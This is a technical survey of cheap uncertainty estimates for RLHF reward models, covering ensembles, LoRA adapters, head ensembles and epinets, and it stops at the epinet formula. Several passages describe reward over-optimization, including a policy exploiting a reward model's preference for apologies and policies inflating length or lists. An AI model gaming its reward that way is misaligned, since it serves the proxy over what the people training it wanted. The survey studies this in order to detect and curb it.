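# Cheap epistemic uncertainty estimates for billion-parameter reward models

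## What a reward model can be unsure about

A reward model is a language model modified to score responses to prompts. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model then stands in for the raters while the developers train a second language model, the policy, to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use a reward model because human labels are expensive. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes for each.

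A reward model outputs one number per response, which doesn't show whether the model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none. An uncertainty estimate can help show this, and developers can use it to decide which responses a person should review. A low-confidence score can have several causes, and more labels remove only some of them. The two quantities that are easiest to get from a reward model (how close two scores are, and how much scores vary across several models) are both misleading.

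### How comparisons become scores

The starting point is a pretrained language model. Developers remove its last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a small layer with a single output. The large network that remains is the backbone. It turns a prompt and response into a vector, the embedding, usually taken at the last token of the text. The new layer is the head, and it maps the embedding to a reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, list embeddings of 4,096 numbers for the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA and Mistral models and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. In the simplest design the head is linear:

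r(x, y) = w · z(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, z the embedding and w the head's weights. On a seven-billion-parameter backbone, such a head has 4,096 weights, less than a millionth of the model. Several estimators therefore keep compute low by working on the head alone.

Raters supply choices and not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers y to y′ depend only on the gap between their rewards:

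p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The left-hand side is the preference probability and the quantity inside σ is the score difference. A score difference of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training then looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Writing y⁺ for the response the rater chose and y⁻ for the other, it minimizes the average over n comparisons of

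−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A comparison adds about 0.05 to the sum if the model gave the winner a probability of 0.95, and about 3 if it gave the winner 0.05. Gradient descent usually adjusts the backbone and head together. If the backbone stays fixed, the problem reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings, as Liu and colleagues point out, and we can use ordinary statistical theory to estimate how uncertain w is.

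### Why the policy leaves the training data behind

The comparisons cover a fixed set of responses from the models the developers had when they collected the labels, but training changes what the policy writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the distribution behind the comparisons and how well it does so on the optimized policy's own responses. The gap tends to widen as training goes on, because training searches for responses with high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a harder search finds more of the overrated ones.

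Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, illustrate the mechanism with three options, the worst of which has by far the noisiest reward estimate. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, a policy that followed the estimates alone ended up worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that also took the variances into account. They built the example to make this point, so the size of the difference means little, but its direction is general.

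Real cases look less tidy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which the policy then exploited. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) plots the typical course of such a run on medical questions. The training score and a separate "gold" score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The training score then climbed to 72% while the gold score declined, and by step 600 the policy was worse than it had been at the peak. The rewards came from written rubrics rather than a learned reward model, but the paper cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues as establishing the same pattern for learned reward models.

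None of this shows up in accuracy on held-out comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The models performed almost equally well on validation data from the same source as the training data. The largest scored 71.4% on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of sixteen candidate summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. This is a strict test of agreement, since several of the sixteen may be about equally good. The rank correlation between models' scores is a fairer test, and it also fell as RLHF moved the policy away from its starting point. The labels constrained the models' scores on responses similar to the training data but allowed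 them to differ on other responses.

### Ignorance and disagreement

A reward model may give a preference probability of 0.5 because raters split evenly on the pair, or because its training data contained nothing similar. Uncertainty from disagreement or noise among raters is called aleatoric, and more labels would not remove it. Uncertainty from too little data is called epistemic. More labels would reduce it, so only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to pay for them.

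A single trained model cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because training settles on one hypothesis and discards all the others, including those that fit the data about as well (Sale, Hofman et al., 2024, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*). The model's preference probability describes how a rater's choice might vary, but not how much the discarded hypotheses would have differed. Expressing epistemic uncertainty requires a spread of preference probabilities for the same pair, and the simplest way to get one is to train several models.

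Given such a spread, the law of total variance does the separating. Let Y be 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p be the preference probability, which now varies from model to model. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives the decomposition for a yes-or-no label:

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The term E[p(1 − p)] is the average noise that the individual models predict in the rater's choice, and is the aleatoric part. The term Var(p) is the spread between the models, and is the epistemic part. Take five models that all give 0.5, and another five that give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9:

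| Preference probabilities | Average | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

In the lower row, the squared distances from the average are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16, and their mean is 0.40/5 = 0.08. The totals match across rows because the total depends only on the average probability. Published figures for the same situation can differ by a constant factor. Many software packages divide by four instead of five, which gives 0.10, and the general formula for several classes sums over both labels, which doubles every figure.

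Many papers use entropy instead of variance. Total uncertainty is then the entropy of the average probability, the aleatoric part is the average of the models' entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between them, called mutual information. For the five spread-out models, mutual information is 0.26 bits out of a total of 1. The two measures usually agree, but not always. Two models giving 0.1 and 0.3 have the same variance as two giving 0.4 and 0.6, 0.01, but mutual information is 0.047 bits for the first pair and 0.029 for the second. Variance stays the same when all the probabilities shift equally, which Sale and colleagues list as a desirable property for a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

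Hüllermeier and Waegeman note in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that variance, oddly, is not largest when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which one might call complete ignorance. The variance is then 0.083, while an ensemble with half its members at 0 and half at 1 has a variance of 0.25. This is hardly a fault when choosing which pairs to label, since a single label on a pair that splits the ensemble this way would contradict half its members.

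A zero in the epistemic column shows that these five models agree, but models can agree because they share a mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every member of an ensemble gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the user. The variety among the models therefore limits how good the estimate can be.

The other qualification is that whether disagreement between raters is aleatoric, or irreducible, depends on the model's inputs. The usual Bradley-Terry assumption is that there is one fixed reward function and all the noise lies in the rater's choice. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, concludes from this that any uncertainty about the reward itself must be epistemic. But raters differ in values, expertise and care, and Liu and colleagues describe models that take the rater's identity or background as an input.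 These models can predict some of the disagreement that would otherwise look like noise. For an ordinary reward model, which takes only the prompt and response, the disagreement is aleatoric.

### The score difference as a free estimate

Every reward model provides one uncertainty estimate without extra compute. When the difference between two responses' scores is small, the preference probability is near 0.5 and the preference is uncertain. Any method that uses more compute has to improve on this baseline.

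The table shows why the score difference is a weak measure of epistemic uncertainty. A difference of 0 can come from a true tie, where all five models give 0.5, or from ignorance, if the only model used is the middle one in the lower row. A large difference can also mislead. Someone who had trained only the model that gives 0.9 would see a difference of 2.2 and consider the verdict safe, though another run of the same training might have given 0.1. At best, the size of the difference tracks total uncertainty, and a single model's difference can fail to track even that.

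Gleave and Irving tested the baseline as a way to choose which comparisons to label. They used a 417-million-parameter reward model and a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one whose preference probability was closest to 0.5, up to 4,096 labels in all. The resulting model was no more accurate, within noise, than one trained on a random selection. They conjecture that the aleatoric part varies so much from pair to pair in this data that it obscures the epistemic part, so the rule kept selecting pairs on which raters choose almost at random. The experiment does not establish this. Choosing by the variance across an ensemble should have avoided the problem, but it also did no better than random selection, which Gleave and Irving attribute mostly to the poor quality of the ensemble's estimates.

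There is another reason to distrust small differences, and it needs no experiment. For a linear head, Liu and colleagues write the information that one comparison adds about the weights as

p(1 − p) Δz Δzᵀ

where Δz is the difference between the two embeddings. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a score difference of 0, as the baseline would have it. But two responses that differ by a comma also have a score difference near 0, and for them Δz is close to 0 too, so the label teaches the model next to nothing. An informative pair has a preference probability away from 0 and 1 and embeddings that lie well apart.

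### A reward has no level of its own

The variation in a response's score across several trained models is an unreliable measure of uncertainty, because the training loss contains only differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every reward for one prompt and subtracting 20 from every reward for another does not change the loss. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant depends on chance details of initialization and training.

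Suppose three models score a pair of responses (5, 4), (1, 0) and (−3, −4). All three score the first response 1 point higher than the second, so they predict the same probability, 0.73, that a rater will prefer it. Yet their rewards for the first response have a variance of 10.7, which looks like severe disagreement. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that high variance in an ensemble's rewards can mean either real uncertainty or convergence to different but equivalent solutions. These differences in offset also affect cautious ways of combining scores. For example, taking the lowest reward in this ensemble would always mean using the third model's, only because its scores are shifted lower.

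Banerjee and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained ten linear heads on one frozen two-billion-parameter backbone and used them to score the responses in RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. RewardBench consists of pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. For each pair, they computed the variance across the ten heads in two ways.

| Part of RewardBench | Mean variance of the better response's reward | Mean variance of the score difference |
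|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the heads' errors on two responses were unrelated, subtracting one reward from the other would roughly double the variance. The variance fell in every row, so most of the spread in raw rewards was common to both responses. The ranking changed too, since the heads look slightly more uncertain about reasoning than about chat by raw rewards, but are 26 times more uncertain about chat by score differences. A developer who allocated a labelling budget by the middle column would have spent much of it on the wrong category. The 0.09 doesn't show that the heads are good at judging reasoning, because heads that share a backbone will agree on the difference between any two responses with nearly identical embeddings, even if they are wrong about it.

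Uncertainty should therefore be measured on score differences, or on preference probabilities, which depend only on those differences. An equivalent method is to centre the rewards by subtracting each model's average score over several responses to the same prompt. All three models above then give (0.5, −0.5). Removing the average loses little, because policy training doesn't use it. Xu and colleagues show that in common training methods that sample a group of responses per prompt, the signal that reaches the policy is an average of score differences within the group.

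One can also deal with the constant during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))². For the three models the sums are 9, 1 and −7, and the penalty pulls each towards 0 without changing the difference between the two rewards. *RewardUQ* adopts the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Subtracting at scoring time is safer, because the penalty acts only on training prompts and the models' levels may not stay aligned on new kinds of prompts, which are the ones of interest.

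A more thorough remedy is to change the model. Xu and colleagues train a pairwise model, which reads both responses at once and outputs the score difference, so no constant arises. Their method scores every ordered pair, so four responses to a prompt require twelve runs, compared with four for an ordinary reward model. Absolute ratings of single responses would also determine the level, but such data are scarcer than comparisons.

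The model's uncertainty about a single output must therefore be measured against a reference for the same prompt, such as a response from the policy before RLHF or the average over a few samples. The choice of reference matters because the variance of the difference includes any uncertainty about the reference. A strange reference makes every output look uncertain, and an average over several samples is less prone to this than a single response.

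Uncertainty about a preference can be measured on score differences or on preference probabilities, and the two can give different results. If two models give score differences of −1 and 1, and another two give 4 and 6, both pairs have the same variance on the reward scale. As probabilities, the first pair becomes 0.27 and 0.73, so the models disagree about which response is better. The second becomes 0.98 and 0.998, so both models strongly favor the same response. The variance of the preference probability is more relevant for deciding which verdicts to check, while the variance of the score difference is more relevant for learning how much better one response is than another.

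### How to tell whether an estimate is any good

Expected calibration error measures whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Predictions are sorted into bins, and the error is the average gap between a bin's mean preference probability and the share of its cases in which raters agreed, weighted by bin size. If predictions in a bin average 0.8 and raters agree 70% of the time, that bin's gap is 0.1. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, since which response comes first is arbitrary. With both orders counted, a model that always outputs 0.5 has a calibration error of exactly 0 even though it is useless, so the measure is never enough on its own. Calibration of confidence bounds is a separate topic that belongs with the tests on shifted data.

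Rank correlation between uncertainty and error, usually Spearman's, measures how closely the ranking of pairs by uncertainty matches their ranking by error. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Measuring the error in a preference probability requires the true probability, but a single human label gives only a yes or a no. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one model on all their human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew artificial labels from them to train an ensemble. The ensemble's variance correlated with its error at 0.25 with three members and at no more than 0.36 with 42. Reward models of this kind were reasonably well calibrated on the human labels, so a model can be well calibrated even when its uncertainty is a poor guide to where its errors are.

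Error-detection AUROC needs only ordinary labels. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two wrong verdicts have uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.03, and three right ones have 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the wrong verdict scores higher in five of the six pairings, and the AUROC is 0.83. A verdict on an evenly split pair is wrong half the time however much data the model has seen, so an estimator can also raise its AUROC by detecting aleatoric uncertainty. The plain score difference can therefore have a high AUROC and still be a poor guide to which labels are worth buying.

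## Training several reward models: full and LoRA ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons, and the spread of their scores is the uncertainty estimate. The method works if the scores are close together on outputs like the training data and spread out on outputs unlike it. The scores vary less than they should when the reward models all start from the same pretrained model, and much of the research on these ensembles tries to explain or fix this.

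### The procedure for a full ensemble

The recipe of Gleave and Irving is typical.

1. Copy the weights of the pretrained language model K times, once per member.
2. Give each copy a new head, using a different random seed for each.
3. Bootstrap the data, so that each member trains on a different sample. Gleave and Irving gave every comparison a weight of either 2 or 0 for each member, with equal chance, and kept those weights in later passes through the data. Each member therefore learned from about half the comparisons.
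4. Fine-tune every member separately, backbone included, on the usual preference loss.
5. Score both responses with every member and take the standard deviation of the score differences.

Let dₖ = rₖ(x, y) − rₖ(x, y′) be the score difference from member k, and d̄ the average over the members. The last step is then

u(x, y, y′) = √( Σₖ (dₖ − d̄)² / (K − 1) )

If five members give score differences of 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.8 and u is 0.68. About two thirds of the variance comes from the one member that prefers the other response. For an estimate about a single output, y′ is a reference response to the same prompt. Gleave and Irving took the variance of the preference probabilities instead, which changes only step 5. Developers built many later ensembles in much the same way, but in order to subtract the spread from the reward during policy training.

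A full ensemble of K reward models requires K times as much training, storage and scoring as a single model. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not run an ensemble of three seven-billion-parameter models during policy training, because all three had to be loaded at once.

### Adapters in place of copies

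Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes a member smaller by freezing the pretrained weights and training a correction to them. Where a layer of the backbone multiplies its input by a matrix W₀, member k multiplies it by

W₀ + BₖAₖ

Here Aₖ has r rows and Bₖ has r columns, where the rank r is small. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, the two matrices hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. These matrices make up the member's LoRA adapter. All members share W₀, but each has its own adapter and head. The formula for u stays the same. Sharing W₀ mainly reduces memory use, since every member still needs its own pass through the backbone.

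Training usually starts with Aₖ random and Bₖ at zero. The product BₖAₖ is then zero, so all members begin with identical backbones and differ only in their heads.

Zhang and colleagues found that adapters alone performed poorly because the backbone had not yet been trained to predict rewards. They therefore first fine-tuned the whole backbone, with three heads attached, on one set of comparisons. They then froze it and trained three adapters and their heads on a second set. A developer who already has a good reward model can skip the first stage, but should reserve some comparisons for the second. The gradients are small on data the backbone already fits, so training on that data does little to make the adapters differ.

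### A negative result on choosing labels

Gleave and Irving also used ensembles to choose which comparisons to label in the experiment described earlier, where picking those with the smallest score differences did no better than picking at random. That experiment used their 417-million-parameter model and comparisons of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Their other tests included models with 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

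They tried two ensemble-based rules for choosing comparisons to label. One chose the comparison on which the members' preference probabilities varied most. The other, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five training runs, neither rule did significantly better than random selection after 1,024 or 4,096 labels, either on Reddit posts or on a shifted test set of 2,284 comparisons of news summaries. Thompson sampling was unlikely to work, since the model isn't necessarily unsure about a summary with a high reward. The variance rule's failure needs explaining because that rule targets epistemic uncertainty directly.

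Perhaps the estimates were bad, or the rule used good estimates poorly, or all the comparisons were about equally informative and no rule could have done better. To test the estimates on their own, Gleave and Irving used the artificial labels described earlier, where a model trained on all the human data (the oracle) supplies the true probabilities. They measured error as the KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The highest rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was 0.36, with 42 members, which they calculate explains only 13% of the variation in error. Larger models did modestly better. Bootstrapping seemed to help a little, but the confidence intervals with and without it overlapped.

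The oracle in this test was itself a reward model, so the test favored the ensemble by not counting any mistakes the two shared.

Ensembles had done better on simulated robots and Atari games, where Christiano and colleagues used a similar variance rule and saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks. Their networks started from random weights. Gleave and Irving suspected that ensembles did worse with language models because every member starts from the same pretrained model. They reasoned that fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, which would also keep the members close to each other.

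They also suggested that ensembles of thousands might be good enough, because the correlation rose with the number of members, but this seems doubtful. If members' score differences follow a normal distribution, a variance computed from K members has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% for three members and 22% for 42. Most of the noise from having too few members was therefore gone by 42, yet the correlation was still only 0.36. The remaining error must come mostly from what the members have in common.

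The selection result is weaker evidence than the correlation. Summarization is a narrow task, and Gleave and Irving note that random choice may be a strong baseline there. Even with all the training comparisons, their reward models matched raters only 61% to 65% of the time on new Reddit posts. That is not far above guessing, so one rule had little room to beat another. The rules could also choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and new pairs might have improved the model more.

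### Why members agree when they are wrong

Write each member's score difference as

dₖ = d* + b + eₖ

where d* is the correct difference, b is an error common to all members and eₖ is the member's own error. The standard deviation across members depends only on the eₖ. The shared error b cancels when we subtract the average, so it could be enormous and u would not change. Adding members doesn't help, because the average settles on d* + b. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the matching result for policies: as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, a policy trained on its average reward approaches the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

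Ranking outputs by uncertainty can still be correct when the members share an error. If b were always, for example, three times the typical size of eₖ, u would be too small everywhere but would still rank outputs correctly. The ranking fails when b is large and the eₖ are small, which is likely for outputs far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between the two verdicts and underestimate it far away. RLHF pushes the policy into regions where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

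They found several cases of this. In the data for their dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After RLHF, about half of responses were lists for the policy trained on a five-member ensemble, and also for the policies trained on three of the five members individually. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the source. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The five members had different pretraining seeds, so a common backbone cannot explain why they agreed, but they did share training data. In the summarization data, for example, raters slightly favored longer summaries, and every member could learn and exaggerate that preference. Bootstrapping doesn't prevent this, because each resample contains the same bias.

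How much ensemble members share depends on when their training separates, and papers' descriptions of this can be misleading. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) calls its ten reward models independently trained, but they are heads that separated only after most of the training was done on a single model.

### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the experiment needed to test Gleave and Irving's conjecture. At each model size, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained 25 reward models from them. Each seed determined the initial weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They could then compare reward models from the same pretrained model with reward models from different ones.

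The table gives the share of cases in which two reward models picked the same best summary out of sixteen. Chance would give 6%.

| Size of reward model | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% |

Reward models from the same pretrained model were more alike than those from different ones at every size, as conjectured, but the gap narrowed from 25 points at the smallest size to 17 at the largest. On the dialogue task, it narrowed from 21 to 11. The common starting point may therefore matter less for an eight-billion-parameter model than it did for Gleave and Irving's, though three sizes are too few to rely on this.

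The same experiment also shows how much of a model's overconfidence each kind of ensemble can reveal. When a three-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices at 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining seed scored those summaries at 2.63, and models with other seeds scored them at 2.35. If we take the last figure as the most accurate, the first model overestimated the reward by 0.53, and comparing it with the same-seed models reveals only 0.25 of that. The true overestimate may be larger, since models with different seeds also share errors.

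Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds also chose better responses. Three-billion-parameter reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary summary from the same policy. Picks made by averaging the scores of five members with different pretraining seeds won 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five members that shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for a single model. For dialogue, with 32 candidates, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the members, so it may share their errors. When a separate language model judged the picks, both kinds of ensemble still beat single models, but the difference between the two kinds was significant only for summaries.

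These win rates reflect the quality of the average score, which can improve while the spread remains a poor guide to error. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average did not help at the largest size, where it won 89.5% on summaries against 90.0% for the plain average. Few developers can pretrain several large models, but they could instead fine-tune members from different published model families, which would take much less compute. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this, and the families' pretraining data probably overlap a good deal.

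### Pushing adapters apart

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to make the ensemble members more varied during fine-tuning. They found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected that members that learn only a small update to the same weights must end up alike.

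Their remedy stacks the matrices A₁, …, A_K of a layer into one tall matrix A. If all members are identical, the stack has rank r, and if their rows are all linearly independent, it has rank Kr. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Training then tries to increase

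λ ‖A‖* / ‖A‖F

along with the fit to the comparisons. Take five members whose A matrices have a single row each, all of equal length. The ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and √5, or 2.24, if they are perpendicular.

The term can do little except keep the members from drifting together, because the ratio starts near its maximum. Random vectors with 4,096 entries are already close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/64. Different A matrices also don't guarantee different rewards, which depend on Bₖ and the head as well. Zhai and colleagues apply the preference loss to the members' average score, not to each member's score. If one member's score difference is 5 too high and another's is 5 too low, the loss is the same as if both were right. Part of the spread is therefore arbitrary. Separately trained members avoid this problem because each has to fit the data.

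Zhai and colleagues compared five-member ensembles with ordinary full fine-tuning. The small model judged summaries and the large one judged dialogue.

| Backbone | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 330 million | Full fine-tuning | 69.4% | 0.485 |
| | LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Full fine-tuning | 68.5% | 0.515 |
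| | LoRA ensemble | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| | LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The diversity term made no difference to the small model and added one point of accuracy to the large one. The calibration errors are hard to interpret, because a model that is right 70% of the time would have an error of only 0.2 even if it assigned a confidence of 0.5 to every verdict. Zhai and colleagues also rescaled the score differences so that the largest in the test set had a confidence of 0.99, so their figures can't be compared with those from other papers.

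Their better evidence is how the spread changed as a policy trained. With the ordinary LoRA ensemble, uncertainty rose steeply until the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 50, which made it hard to tell good outputs from those of an over-optimized policy at divergences of roughly 50 to 100. With the diversity term, uncertainty kept rising gradually. This is the right pattern, but it shows only that uncertainty grows with distance from the starting policy, not that the most uncertain outputs at a given distance are the ones with the wrong scores. They also computed the spread on raw rewards, so it includes the arbitrary offsets between members.

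In tests on images, LoRA ensemble members were more diverse than fully fine-tuned ones in both their weights and their predictions. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 members of each kind, all trained from the same pretrained vision model. On CIFAR-100, a standard image-classification task, the LoRA ensemble had a calibration error of 0.035, against 0.100 for the full ensemble. But a single LoRA model had an error of only 0.014, so the advantage came from LoRA itself and not from combining members. On photographs of skin lesions, combining members did reduce the error, from 0.085 for one LoRA model to 0.037 for the ensemble. None of these tasks involved preferences or a policy searching for high scores, so it remains open whether LoRA reward models are more alike than fully fine-tuned ones.

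### Full, LoRA and last-layer ensembles compared

Zhang and colleagues compared full, LoRA and last-layer ensembles, each with three members, on a seven-billion-parameter Llama backbone. The members of a last-layer ensemble share one backbone and differ only in their heads. In the table, M is the number of weights in the backbone, L the number in a head and A the number in an adapter. The scores are MT-Bench results for policies trained on each ensemble's average reward. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions.

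| Design | Weights to store | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3M + 3L | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Last-layer | M + 3L | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| LoRA | M + 3L + 3A | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

The LoRA ensemble scored highest, but its lead is only slightly larger than the margins of error. The 4.16 is also puzzling, because the paper presents these scores as results of PPO, a policy-training algorithm, yet Zhang and colleagues could not run the full ensemble with PPO. In a test without PPO, the ensembles picked the best of 50, 100 or 200 responses. GPT-4 judged the picks over ten repetitions, and the full and LoRA designs did best. LoRA members thus seem to do about as well as full ones while using a fraction of the memory.

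This comparison again uses the average reward. Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation and found no significant difference. Eisenstein and colleagues found much the same. For Zhai and colleagues, a penalty of this kind did stop true quality from declining during RLHF. But it changed both how far the policy moved and which outputs it favored, so the result doesn't establish that the spread between the models' scores identifies the wrong ones.

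*RewardUQ*, which scored the uncertainty estimates themselves, is the most direct recent test of LoRA ensembles on reward models. LoRA ensembles did better than frozen-backbone methods when both started from a general-purpose Qwen3 model, but lost much of that advantage when both started from a model already trained to predict rewards. The test stopped at four billion parameters because of the compute required, which is also why recent work on label selection, such as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), uses an ensemble of small heads on a frozen backbone.

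### Choices for a builder

**Number of members.** The relative standard error given above falls from 100% with three members to 71% with five, 53% with eight and 37% with sixteen. Zhang and colleagues used three, which is enough for averaging scores, but the spread on any one pair is then almost meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues used five, and *RewardUQ* used eight. Eight is a reasonable choice for ranking outputs by uncertainty. Doubling to sixteen doubles the scoring time, and adding members does not reveal errors that they all share.

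**Adapter rank.** A higher rank lets ensemble members move further from the shared backbone and adds little compute to scoring. Mühlematter and colleagues used ranks from 4 to 64 depending on the task, with 64 for a dataset of 5,089 species. *RewardUQ* fixed the rank at 16 and tuned other settings, so 16 is a starting point but hasn't been shown to be best. A builder can try ranks 8, 16 and 64 and measure the error-detection AUROC of each on held-out comparisons, preferably of a kind missing from the training data.

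Bootstrapping with weights of 0 and 2 removes half of each member's labels, and any two members still have half of their remaining labels in common. Gleave and Irving could not show that the added variety made up for the lost labels. When labels are scarce, which is when uncertainty estimates are most useful, it seems better to give every member all the data and rely on different seeds for variety.

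**Regularization towards the initial weights.** *RewardUQ* penalizes the squared distance between each member's weights and their own random starting values, which can preserve variety among the members. For example, if the embeddings of the two responses in each training pair never differ along some direction, the preference loss doesn't affect a linear head's weight in that direction. The penalty then holds the weight at its starting value, which is different for each member, so the members will disagree about any new pair that does differ along that direction. Ordinary weight decay would pull this weight to zero in every member, so they would agree about such pairs despite having no data on them.

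With LoRA adapters the penalty can have the opposite effect. If every Bₖ starts at zero, pulling it back towards zero draws all the members towards the same backbone, and only the heads keep their random differences. This favors a weak penalty. *RewardUQ* tried strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for its LoRA ensembles and never found the strongest to be best. The builder could instead start each Bₖ at small random values, so that the penalty holds the members near slightly different backbones, but would need to check that those values are too small to harm accuracy.

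## Small heads on one shared backbone: head ensembles and epinets

Each member of a LoRA ensemble needs its own pass through the backbone, which takes nearly all the compute used in scoring. Head ensembles and epinets need only one pass, because their members share the same backbone and all the variation comes from small networks that read its embedding. This makes a hundred members practical instead of five or eight, but they share even more of the model than LoRA members do.

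### One pass through the backbone

A head ensemble scores a pair of responses in three steps.

1. Run the backbone once on each response and keep the embedding.
2. Feed each embedding to all K heads.
3. For each head, subtract one reward from the other, then take the standard deviation of the K score differences.

If the backbone stays frozen, training also takes less compute. The developer can run every training response through the backbone once, store the embeddings and train the heads on them. At two bytes per number, embeddings of 4,096 numbers for both responses in 60,000 comparisons take up just under a gigabyte.

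The smallest heads are linear. Banerjee and colleagues trained one complete reward model for 51 hours on four GPUs, then added nine more heads, froze the backbone and trained the heads for another seven hours. The ten heads have 20,480 weights in total. The ensemble takes 9.34 gigabytes on disk, about the same as a single model, while ten separate models would need roughly 90 gigabytes.

On a frozen backbone, the preference loss is convex in a linear head's weights, and with enough varied comparisons it has a single minimum. Ten linear heads trained to convergence on the same data would all reach that minimum, so their spread would be zero everywhere. The heads of Banerjee and colleagues did differ, but perhaps only because training stopped early. Their optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 or less can move it by about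 0.02. Random starting weights in a layer of this width are usually about that large. Much of the measured spread may therefore be left over from initialization and be a poor guide to which comparisons were missing.

Most later designs use multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) as heads, with one or more hidden layers between the embedding and the reward. Their loss has many minima, so heads with different starting weights can learn different functions. How much those functions differ still depends on chance in the initialization, whereas the epinet introduces variation by design.

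### The epinet

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, designed the epinet as an attachment to any existing network and tested it on image classifiers. For a reward model the formula is

r(x, y, ξ) = r₀(x, y) + h(sg[z(x, y)], ξ)

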